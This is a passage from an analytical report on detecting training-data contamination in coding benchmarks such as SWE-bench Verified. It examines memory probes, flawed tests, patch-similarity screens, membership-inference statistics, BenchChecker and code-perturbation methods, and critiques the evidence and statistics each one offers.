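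The best published example is the Django task django-11099. Django checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break would pass. In two places, the gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash no information about the task except its ID, and asked for the task text and the patch. Gemini described the bug, named the file and wrote out both changes with the correct line numbers.

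Many programmers would think of `\Z` once they knew the problem, but the ID consists of the project's name and a pull request number, neither of which describes the problem. Gemini could only have connected that number with the bug if it had seen the two together in training, either in the benchmark or in the pull request.

The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 recited four lines of code and a comment from the astronomy library Astropy, all of which the gold patch deletes. OpenAI presents this as recall of the change that the pull request introduced, but the lines were in Astropy's source code before the fix, and an agent attempting the task can read them there. The recital shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude knew the fix, especially as GPT-5's question had already described what the fix was for.

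GPT-5.2's example is the `authenticate()` task, django-11451. GPT-5 quoted part of the issue's title, about not querying the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 replied with two lines containing the correct condition, including a check for a missing password, which the hint had not mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines above the code that looks for a username under another field name, such as an email address, so its version would reject logins that the existing code accepts. GPT-5.2 was probably trained on the fix but reproduced it imperfectly.

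OpenAI says that every model it tested could reproduce a gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. It doesn't say how many tasks, so the audit doesn't give a value for c, the contaminated share in the earlier formula, or show which of the three companies has the biggest problem.

The same test on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI later audited in July 2026, found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch. The difference may come partly from patch length. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of coding tasks from the data company Scale AI, compares the size of its refactoring tasks with those in both benchmarks. Its ratios imply that a typical SWE-bench Pro patch is ten to fifteen times as long as one in Verified. A patch that long would be much harder for a model to recite in full, even if the model had seen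 it just as often.

A little probability helps in judging both successes and failures. Let r be the chance that a probe draws the answer out of a model that has memorised it, and g the chance that a model which has not memorised it produces the answer anyway. Then

after a success, the odds of memorisation are multiplied by r / g

after a failure, they are multiplied by (1 − r) / (1 − g)

Suppose a model that trained on a task reproduces the answer with probability r = 0.6, and a model that never saw it does so with probability g. If the fix is short and obvious, g might be 0.3, and a success doubles the odds that the model trained on the task. If the answer includes line numbers or an oddly worded comment, g might be 0.001, and a success multiplies the odds by 600. A failure is weak evidence in both cases, since it multiplies the odds by 0.57 in the first and 0.40 in the second. A probe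 can clear a model only if r is close to 1. To measure r, someone would have to train a model on known tasks until it had memorised them and then probe it, and OpenAI reports no such test. Its probe also left out reasoning models, so it covers few of the top models on the leaderboards.

### Flawed tests and unstated requirements

A model's ability to reproduce a patch when prompted does not by itself show that memorization raised its benchmark score. OpenAI's evidence that memorization raises scores comes from the other half of its audit, which examined the tests.

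The company took 138 tasks, 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require a particular implementation and reject other correct ones, as with the function name `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. In 26, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't specify. For example, one pull request to SymPy fixed three faults in a function for finding roots, but the benchmark's task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had assorted faults.

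The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed in this audit, which a strong model had trouble with and where one would expect broken tests. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500, but OpenAI did not review all 500.

These faults matter for contamination because a model can meet an unstated requirement by remembering it. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. Its example is the `edit_only` task described earlier, in which GPT-5.2 drew on Django's release notes. So a model can pass by knowing a project's public documentation, even if its training data never included the issue or the gold patch.

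This gives a rough check on very high scores. If the 82 flawed tasks can't be passed without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic has kept reporting scores on the benchmark, and a table that R&D World (2026) published in June lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, or 475 tasks. To reach that score, the model must have solved at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks.

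Models may have reached some of those solutions without having memorized them. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a capable model could still infer what the maintainers would have named something, or write a broader fix than the issue requests. OpenAI also selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have passed some of them occasionally. Still, above about 84%, the benchmark measures something other than the ability to fix the bug described, and a model that scores in the nineties is regularly meeting requirements that reviewers thought it had no fair way of knowing.

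### Comparing answers from separate sessions

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, proposes a way to detect recall without asking for it. The model solves the same task several times in separate sessions that share no history. The premise is that a model reciting a memorised patch will give the same answer every time, whereas a model that reasons its way to a solution will vary. Song combines three measurements into one score:

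score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

Here g is the average textual similarity between the answers and the gold patch (not the guessing rate above), d is the diversity of the answers, and s is how much their similarity to the gold patch varies. Song treats 0.6 or more as contaminated.

The experiment ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, showing it only the issue text. Three of the tasks were the examples from OpenAI's audit, two from Django and one from Astropy. On each Django task, the model gave five identical answers that closely matched the gold patch, scoring 1.000 on django-11451 and 0.956 on django-11099. On the Astropy task, it gave five different answers and scored 0.509. Song concludes that Opus 4.6 had memorised the Django answers and worked out the Astropy one for itself, and that contamination seems to be all or nothing.

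The premise fails when a task has only one natural fix. Any competent model will then write a patch that matches the gold patch in every session, and the score will be close to 1 whether or not the model has seen the task. Both Django fixes involve just two lines. They were also the only two of the nine tasks that Opus 4.6 solved when its patches were tested, passing ten times out of ten while the other seven tasks failed every time. Song deliberately chose hard control tasks, which fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards had solved. The experiment therefore compares two easy tasks with hard ones and can't separate the effect of ease from that of recall.

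An even simpler explanation for these two tasks is that Opus 4.6 could have copied the fixes from the Django bug reports, which it was given in every session. The issue for django-11451 proposes the same two lines that the maintainers later merged, and the one for django-11099 recommends ending the pattern with `\Z`. The problem is widespread in SWE-bench. Song cites a manual review by other researchers that found the solution in the issue or its comments for 32.67% of successful patches.

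Song offers two further signs of recall, which have the same weakness. The model answered the Django tasks in about five seconds, compared with 17 or more for the tasks that Song classes as reasoned, and it wrote the patch without analyzing the problem first. But its Django answers were 154 and 256 tokens long, while the reasoned ones ran to more than 1,000. Short answers take less time, and easy problems need less analysis. Length also affects diversity. Song ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token, so its answers vary only because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware. These differences have many more chances to change the text in a long answer.

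The result for another Astropy task, astropy-7606, is hard to reconcile with the premise. Opus 4.6 gave nearly the same answer in all five sessions, but that answer was unlike the gold patch. Song suggests that the model had memorised some other solution, perhaps from an online discussion. The answer could equally be an obvious fix that the model would produce without having memorised it, so the similarity across sessions may not be a sign of memorisation.

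How that task is labeled also affects the p-value. Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and clean tasks, with a p-value of 0.012, but grouped the tasks after seeing how the model behaved. Under the labels set in advance, the three suspects include the Astropy task that scored 0.509, and two of the other six tasks score higher. The same test then gives a p-value of 0.048. Song acknowledges that nine tasks and one model are a small sample. Running the method on easy tasks newer than the model would show how often the model gives identical answers when recall is impossible.

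### How developers screen their own results

Developers can see every patch their models submit, so they can check the benchmark run itself for signs of memorisation. The basic check compares each patch with the gold patch. It needs a baseline, because some patches will match by chance even if the model hasn't memorised the answer. One of the benchmark's maintainers, writing on the SWE-bench (2025) blog, measured how often submissions to the public leaderboard contain the exact gold patch, ignoring comments. The average was 6.7% on Verified, about 34 of the 500 tasks, and the highest normal submission reached 13%. On the full SWE-bench, the average was 2.45%. The difference could mean that models have memorised more of Verified, or that the screening for Verified left simpler tasks with more predictable fixes.

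The maintainers now query any submission with a match rate above 20%. Only one has exceeded that level, at 78.7%, and that was due to a mistake. Its file held 2,236 patches instead of 500, apparently including gold patches added by accident. On the 500 tasks that counted, its match rate was an ordinary 3.2%.

Exact matching misses patches that a model has memorized and lightly changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more flexible screen. A Claude model compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the submission came from memory. It looks for distinctive comments and for code copied word for word where other approaches were possible, and it is instructed to ignore overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the gold patch. If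 either check flags any attempt by any of the models compared, Anthropic drops that task for all of them.

There is no obviously correct cutoff for the probability, so Anthropic recalculated the scores at every possible one. Its reference setting of 0.7 is deliberately strict and removes between 8% and 15% of each benchmark. At that setting, Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 points, which allows a lower limit for each lead:

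| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead, all tasks | Lead after screening, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |

Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and says the model made similar gains on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. The conclusion is safest for SWE-bench Pro. If the screen missed as much memorisation as it caught, each lead could shrink by up to 7 points, leaving at least 17.4 points on Pro but perhaps only 6.1 on Verified and 2.5 on Multilingual.

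The screen found signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks. In one case, Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, then appeared to recall the reference solution and submitted its exact helper functions. When Anthropic added the flagged tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level. The flagged tasks are therefore harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers consistent with the new model having memorised some of them. The screening method could also produce part of this pattern. A patch that closely resembles the reference solution usually passes, so the screen mostly flags tasks that at least one model has solved, and the strongest model will have solved most of the hard ones.

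None of this shows how much lower than 93.9% the model would score on an uncontaminated version of the benchmark. The screen can detect memorization only if it shows in the patch. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` and writes the rest of the function in its own way would pass the hidden tests without resembling the gold patch enough to be flagged. Many Verified tasks depend on details like this, so the screen may be missing the kind of memorization that raises scores most.

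Anthropic's announcements contain less detail than its system card. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April, it said in a footnote that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench tasks and that the model's margin over Opus 4.6 held without them. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz objected that Anthropic hadn't named the flagged tasks or given the score without them. The 64.3% it published for SWE-bench Pro was the unscreened score. OpenAI drew attention to the footnote when it released GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%, but according to the same post, it didn't disclose whether its own model showed signs of memorization. Buyers comparing the two scores therefore can't tell how much memorization affected either one.

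Benchmark makers can run a similar check on other companies' models. Raghavendra and colleagues did this with the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, in which an agent must reorganise code without changing what it does. The tasks come from real merged pull requests, so the answers are public. For every passing solution, the researchers calculated the Jaccard similarity between its added lines and those of the gold patch. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. The researchers argue that if a model were reproducing the gold patch from memory, its solutions would cluster near 1. They say the results suggest independent work, but don't claim to have proved that the models are uncontaminated.

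Raghavendra and colleagues describe the overlap as a third to a half of the added lines, but this understates it because the denominator of the Jaccard similarity J counts the lines of both patches. For two patches of equal length, the fraction of each that also appears in the other is 2J / (1 + J), or 68% for Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4. An average can also hide the cluster they were looking for. A model that reproduced the gold patch exactly in half of its solutions and shared nothing with it in the other half would average 0.50.

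Refactoring can produce high overlap without leakage, because it largely means moving existing code, and any correct solution will add many of the same lines back somewhere else. The agent has much more freedom on the benchmark's test-writing tasks, where the similarity was only 0.08 to 0.11. Because of this difference, neither kind of task can serve as a baseline for the other. A second solution to each refactoring task, written by a programmer who had not seen the first, would show how much overlap to expect from independent work.

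## Statistical tests for whether code was in the training data

A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text it is given. Training raises these probabilities for the training text, so unusually high values suggest that a passage was in the training data. This kind of test is called membership inference. In principle, it can detect exposure too slight for the model to recite the text, which a memory probe like OpenAI's would miss. But such tests have a poor record on large models, and some very high contamination figures for code come from using them without a clean comparison group.

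### Four tests based on token probabilities

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that a model gives to the N tokens of a text, each after reading the tokens before it. The loss is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

The loss test treats a text with a low loss as seen. Simple or repetitive text also has a low loss, whether or not the model has seen it, and two other tests try to correct for this. The zlib test divides by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program that shrinks repetitive text the most:

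zlib ratio = L / compressed size

The reference-model test subtracts the loss of a second model on the same text:

reference score = L − L_ref

Ideally, the second model was trained on similar data that did not include the text. Such a model is rarely available, so *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller model from the same family, which had probably been trained on the text too but should have memorised less of it.

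Their own test, Min-K%, looks only at the least probable tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, and a seen text should contain fewer. If E is the number of tokens in the lowest k%, then

Min-K% = (1/E) × (sum of log p over those E tokens)

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least probable k% of tokens, and Shi and colleagues set k to 20. Suppose a ten-token line of code has eight tokens with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.01, perhaps from an odd variable name, while every token in another ten-token line has probability 0.37. Their average losses are almost equal, at 1.01 and 0.99, so the loss test can't separate them. Min-K% uses only the two least probable tokens in each line and gives −4.61 for the first and −0.99 for the second, which makes the second look more like training text.

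Researchers usually grade such tests by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On Wikipedia articles, Min-K% averaged 0.72 across five models, and the loss test averaged 0.67. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes a refinement called Min-K%++, which also normalises each token's log-probability, and a newer variant. All of these tests need the model's token probabilities, which the leading companies generally do not provide for their closed models.

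### Testing whether a model prefers the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test with a known rate of false alarms. The order of the tasks in many benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may assign it a higher probability because it has learned which task follows which.

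The simplest version computes the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in m random orders:

p-value = (1 + number of shuffled versions more probable than the published one) / (m + 1)

With 100 shuffles, the p-value can never fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. A second version gets round this limit by cutting the benchmark into r consecutive pieces and shuffling the tasks within each piece. For piece i it records

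sᵢ = log-probability in published order − average log-probability when shuffled

Without contamination these differences should average zero, which a t-test can check:

t = mean of s / (standard deviation of s / √r)

If 50 pieces have a mean difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, t is about 3.5 and the p-value is below 0.001.

To see how much exposure the test needs, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, each appearing 1 to 100 times. The second version of the test gave p-values below one in ten billion for every set that appeared ten or more times. For the three sets that appeared once, the p-values were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test missed them. In further runs, detection was reliable down to about four copies.

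Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to several 7-billion-parameter models, using multilingual benchmarks and a strict significance level of 0.001, and found contamination in every model except the base version of Gemma. The two results need not conflict, since the benchmarks differ. The test is only valid if the published order of the questions is arbitrary. If similar questions sit next to each other, each makes the next more predictable, and a model may prefer that order without having seen the file. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 parts of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and checked for it by running the test on models that could not have seen the benchmark.

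The ordering test is poorly suited to SWE-bench. The benchmark's answers enter training data mainly through the projects' own source code, where the fixes do not appear in the benchmark's order. A model could therefore have trained on every gold patch without assigning a higher probability to that order. The test could also give false positives if the benchmark file groups tasks by project.

### Why the signal is weak

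Oren and colleagues' failures to detect text that appeared only once in the training data point to a general problem. Developers train a model on much of its pretraining data only once, and a single pass barely changes the probability the model assigns to any one text. Shi and colleagues found that detection gets harder as the training set grows and as the text appears less often in it.

The main results for Min-K% also come from tests that are easier than real detection. The "seen" Wikipedia articles dated from before 2017 and the "unseen" ones from 2023 or later. A model trained in 2022 will assign low probability to the names and events of 2023 in any article, so a test can score well by separating old topics from new ones. In a second experiment, Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88 on books. The seen books were 50 that ChatGPT was known to have memorised, and the unseen books were 50 first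 published in 2023, so both the dates and the choice of books made the test easier.

Most membership inference methods performed close to chance on most kinds of text in the MIMIR test bed, released with *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) starts from that finding. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that when the tests do seem to work, it is usually because a flawed set-up allows a shortcut.

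Puerto and colleagues found that the tests still work when they pool many documents. If training shifts each score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the shift would be undetectable in one document, but across 1,000 independent documents the average would shift by about three standard errors. A researcher might therefore show that a model had seen a benchmark without knowing which tasks it had seen. Training reference models on a scale comparable to the target can also strengthen the signal. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) did this and found that such tests can succeed even after a single pass over the training data, although they are too expensive for most auditors. Larger models were not always easier to test, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had found.

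Code is also difficult to test because its syntax is so regular that a model can predict much of an unseen file, and a fix may change very little of that file. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Astropy task whose gold patch replaces the value `1` with `right`. In a file of 1,000 tokens, raising the probability of one token from 0.01 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by only 0.0045, so the file's score is almost the same with or without the fix.

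*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports much better results for Min-K% on GitHub text, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.83 depending on the model, than on Wikipedia, general web text and medical papers, where AUCs were 0.50 to 0.58. This may be because people copy code so often that a "seen" file could have appeared in training many times.

The tests' good performance on GitHub text does not carry over to individual fixes. Wu and colleagues ran them on StarCoder2, whose training set, The Stack v2, is public. The loss test separated contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks from clean ones with an AUC of 0.47, the zlib test with 0.49 and the reference-model test with 0.45. For detecting whether a whole repository was in the training data, which offers far more text to average over, the reference-model test reached 0.96, Min-K% 0.81 and the loss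 test 0.77. But all 12 SWE-bench Verified repositories are in The Stack v2, so Wu and colleagues had to take the clean examples from 100 repositories created after the dataset's September 2023 cutoff. The higher scores may partly reflect differences between old and new projects, as with the Wikipedia articles.

### Near-total contamination on hardware code

Given this record, a report of near-total contamination based on Min-K% needs careful checking. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriContaminated*, examined two benchmarks for Verilog, a language in which engineers describe circuits. They used Min-K% and a second method, CDD, which flags a task if a model's repeated answers are nearly identical. Both flagged almost every task for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Their results for six of the twelve models on one benchmark, RTLLM, were:

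| Model | Flagged by Min-K% | Flagged by CDD | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8% | 58% | 42% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 10% | 78% | 26% |
| LLaMA 2 | 84% | 24% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the two GPT models' better performance. But they flagged every task above a fixed Min-K% threshold of 0.55, and did not test how often new Verilog problems, which no model could have seen, would also exceed it. With c again as the contaminated share of the benchmark, let t be the share of contaminated tasks that the test flags and u the share of clean tasks that it flags by mistake. Then

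share flagged = ct + (1 − c)u

Suppose the test catches every contaminated task and flags 98% of the benchmark. If it never flags clean tasks, 98% of the benchmark is contaminated. If it flags 95% of clean tasks, the contaminated share is 60%, and if it flags 98% of them, the share is zero. Without a set of tasks known to be clean, we can't measure how often the test flags clean tasks, so the 98% figure is consistent with all three cases. Shi and colleagues did set their threshold for books using examples known to be in the training data and examples known not to be, despite the problem with dates.

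High values of u are quite likely for a capable model. From the paper's description, the researchers seem to have scored the models' own answers, and a model naturally gives high probabilities to tokens it has just chosen. A good model will also be more confident and consistent on easy problems, which raises both measures without any contamination. The other rows of the table also suggest that the measures are unreliable. The two measures disagree widely on CodeQwen 1.5 and LLaMA 2, and Min-K% flags 84% of the tasks for LLaMA 2, which solved none of them. Wang and colleagues call Min-K% less reliable for fine comparisons between models.

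Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, who co-wrote the paper, repeated the figure in a 2026 review, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*. The review attributes near-100% contamination to "most commercial models", although the original finding concerned two, and it does not mention the missing control. These benchmarks are public, so the GPT models may well have seen them, but the original study does not establish how much of them the models saw.

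### BenchChecker

Wu and colleagues designed BenchChecker to work on closed models, which return text but no probabilities. It first tests whether a model was trained on a task's repository, then checks whether the fix was still in that repository at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, it labels the task contaminated.

The repository test uses what Wu and colleagues call signature snippets. These are pieces of code that recur within the repository and contain a target word that is rare elsewhere. The surrounding code must also give little clue to the word, which the researchers check with a small reference model. The program shows the tested model the code up to the target word and collects a set of possible continuations. It counts a hit if any of them contains the exact word. If a model that has never seen the repository would score a hit with probability P₀, then the chance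 of at least k hits in n independent attempts is

p-value = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. With P₀ = 0.1 and 20 snippets, a model that had never seen the repository would average two hits. The probability of six or more is about 0.011, so six hits would be fairly strong evidence of training on the repository.

The result is sensitive to P₀. Wu and colleagues found that detection worked best with P₀ at about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more regular. The same six hits give a p-value of 0.004 at the Python setting and 0.20 at the Java setting. The formula also assumes that the snippets are independent, although code from one repository shares names and structure. If the 20 snippets were really ten pairs that always hit or missed together, six hits would count as three out of ten, and the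 p-value at P₀ = 0.1 would be 0.07. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicate snippets to reduce this problem. They also give more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words, so in practice the p-value works as a score rather than an exact probability.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to 580 repositories created in late 2023, after the reported training cutoffs of three models, which gives some idea of the false alarm rate. At a threshold of 0.05, the test should flag about 5% of them by chance, but it flagged 12% to 14%, depending on the model. They attribute this to old code reused in new repositories, and one flagged project does share its name and much of its content with a project from 2018. A hit can therefore mean that the model was trained on a copy of the code from somewhere else.

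The patch check, which does not involve the model under evaluation, takes the repository as it stood at the training cutoff, strips comments and formatting, and looks for each block of the gold patch in the function where it belongs. A code-embedding model compares the blocks, so small rewrites still count as matches. If the comparison is inconclusive, BenchChecker inserts the later version of the code into the buggy program and runs the benchmark's tests. The reasoning is that model developers usually collect recent copies of repositories, so a fix that survived until the cutoff was probably in the training data.

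Wu and colleagues compared BenchChecker with the four probability tests on six bug-fixing benchmarks. For StarCoder2, BenchChecker's AUC was 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified, where it caught 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. Its lowest AUC was 0.84, on the Java benchmark GrowingBugs, while the other tests were mostly close to 0.5. They report similar results for StarCoder and CodeGen2, and say both models also trained on The Stack v2. This must be a mistake, because both came out in May 2023, four months before that dataset's cutoff, so StarCoder2 is the only one of the three with reliable labels for which tasks were in its training data.

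Even for StarCoder2, BenchChecker and the probability tests use different evidence. The answer key records whether The Stack v2 contains a patch. BenchChecker predicts this by looking in a public copy of the repository from the dataset's cutoff date, while the probability tests infer it from the model. BenchChecker's AUC of 0.95 therefore shows that repository history is a good guide to what a crawl of GitHub contains, but not that BenchChecker is better at detecting what a model has learned.

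The history is very useful for estimating exposure. Wu and colleagues found 78.9% of SWE-bench Verified's patches in The Stack v2, and between 62% and 78% of the patches from each of the other five benchmarks. Using a near-duplicate search, Zhou and colleagues had found that only 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified had leaked into StarCoder's earlier training set. The datasets differ, but much of the gap is probably because short patches are hard to match with long files.

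### Rescored leaderboards

Wu and colleagues removed the tasks labelled contaminated from published leaderboard results and recalculated the scores. The repository test flagged every repository for every closed model they analysed, so the labels depend entirely on the patch check. Most of the fixes predate 2023, and the models' training cutoffs are generally later. A "clean" task is therefore usually one whose fix someone later removed or rewrote, not one newer than the model.

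The top ten SWE-bench Verified submissions scored 5% to 12% lower on the clean tasks, relative to their original scores. But the clean tasks are a harder mix. For the Claude 4 models, for example, 14% of the clean tasks fall in the band that annotators estimated would take a person one to four hours, compared with 5% of the contaminated ones. The last column below uses Wu and colleagues' counts to correct for this, by giving each difficulty band the same weight as in the full benchmark:

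| Submission | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, original difficulty mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed (TRAE) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (EPAM) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenHands) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4 (best submission) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |

The correction removes nearly half of the drop for GPT-5 and more than half for Doubao-Seed and Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of the remaining drop may also be due to difficulty, since the four bands are broad. BenchChecker calls a task contaminated only if every block of its patch survives, so a long patch across several files is more likely to end up in the clean group than a one-line fix. Code that developers keep rewriting may also be harder to repair. Running a model trained without these repositories on both groups would help separate exposure from difficulty, as CodeGen-NL did for MBPP.

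The paper's abstract emphasises drops of more than 20% on medium-difficulty tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 42 tasks in that band (one to four hours), of which 25 are clean for most of the top submissions. Doubao-Seed solved 19 of the 42, including 9 of the clean ones, so its rate fell from 45% to 36%. If the clean tasks and the rest were equally hard, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about one time in eight. All ten submissions show a similar pattern, but seven use Claude 4 models and probably succeed on many of the same tasks, so the ten results are not independent. The Multi-SWE-bench results, with drops of up to 56%, also rest on small numbers. The largest drop was Llama 4's, from solving 20 of 128 tasks to 4 of 58.

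Wu and colleagues also report that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, and take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. They may be right, since GPT-4 still loses about seven points after the correction for difficulty, compared with one to four for the newer models. But weaker models would also lose more if the clean tasks were simply harder, and the same loss in points is a larger percentage of a low score.

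Exposure often did not lead to a correct answer. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 tasks that were labelled contaminated but that all of the top ten submissions failed. In 16 of them the models edited the wrong part of the code, and in 8 they fixed only part of the bug.

The "clean" label is also less certain for newer models, because developers now train on the history of changes as well as on recent copies of the code, and that history still contains fixes that were later deleted. NVIDIA's 12.1 million pull requests are an example. For models trained this way, Wu and colleagues recommend excluding every task from any repository that the first test detects. For the closed models, this would exclude all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

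### Contamination from reinforcement learning

The probability tests were built for training in which a model learns to predict a given text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model's own successful answers, so the model can practise on a benchmark task without training on the gold patch. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* as the first systematic study of how to detect this kind of contamination.

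Their method, Self-Critique, looks for a model that has settled on one way of solving a problem. It asks for a solution, shows the model that solution and asks for a different one. For every token of both answers, it measures the entropy, or how uncertain the model was about what to write next:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible next token v

This gives two sequences of values, E₁ and E₂. The contamination score is their cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers follow the same pattern, reduced if the answers differ in length:

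score = cosine(E₁, E₂) × (shorter length / longer length)

A high score means that the model followed much the same path even when told to change it.

Tao and colleagues tested Self-Critique on two 7-billion-parameter models that they had trained by reinforcement learning on part of each of four problem sets, two from the AIME mathematics competition and two of logic puzzles. Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for the other. The best existing method, which measures how the probabilities change when unrelated text precedes the answer, scored 0.59 and 0.54. The loss test scored 0.51 and 0.53, and Min-K% scored 0.49 and 0.42.

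An AUC of 0.70 is better than chance but too low to establish whether a model was trained on a particular task. The estimates are also imprecise, because each AIME set has only 30 problems, half of them used in training, which gives an AUC of about 0.7 a standard error of roughly 0.1. None of the experiments involved code. If a bug has only one natural fix, a model could give two similar answers without having been trained on it. Song's comparison of separate sessions has the same weakness. The method also needs token probabilities, although using only the three most likely tokens at each step worked nearly as well as using the full list.

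Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found in *LaRA* that contaminated problems leave patterns in a model's internal layers, including stronger reactions to small changes in the input, and that a detector combining these patterns outperforms methods based on the model's output. The detector needs the model's weights, so an outside auditor could use it on open-weight models but not on the closed models that lead most coding benchmarks.

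## Changing the code and testing again

Another way to test for memorisation is to alter a task so that remembered text no longer fits, then measure how far a model's score falls. This works on closed models because it needs neither the training data nor token probabilities. A programmer who understands a bug can fix it whatever names the variables have, whereas a model that relies on a memorised patch may use names that no longer exist. But the altered task may also be harder for a model that has never seen the original, so the fall has two parts:

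fall in score = lost recall + added difficulty

Researchers can estimate the added difficulty by making the same changes to tasks newer than the model, which it can't have memorised. If the changes make old and new tasks harder by the same amount, then

lost recall = fall on old tasks − fall on new tasks

If changing the code lowers a model's score by 11 points on old tasks and 4 points on new ones, lost recall accounts for the 7-point difference. Without the new tasks for comparison, the changes could have caused the whole 11-point drop by making the tasks harder.

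### Rewritten versions of HumanEval

Early experiments of this kind used HumanEval. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite the HumanEval problems in seven ways and tested 51 models. Scores fell by an average of 39.4% relative to the originals. But five of the seven versions change what the program has to do. For example, one original problem is to count the vowels in a string, and the "difficult" version adds a custom list of vowels. The best models of the time solved about 85% of the originals and only about half of the difficult versions, a drop one would expect even if they had memorised nothing.

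The "subtle" version tests memorisation better. It asks for lowercase vowels only, which is no harder, but a model that reproduces the original solution will fail. Bradbury and More (2024), in *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, proposed turning each problem into a template from which a program can generate many such variants.

### Four changes to SWE-bench Verified

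It is much harder to alter a whole repository without breaking it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* presents SchrodingerRepo, a system that gives an agent a different version of the same project each time it attempts a task. It makes four kinds of change:

- Issue text: one language model rewords the issue, another checks that no requirement has gone missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
- Names and paths: the system splits the project's own names into words and replaces each word consistently. "Query" might become "Ledger" and "Set" become "Suite", so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.
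- Order of definitions: functions and classes move around within a file, as far as their dependencies allow.
- Rewritten code: a language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, bug included.

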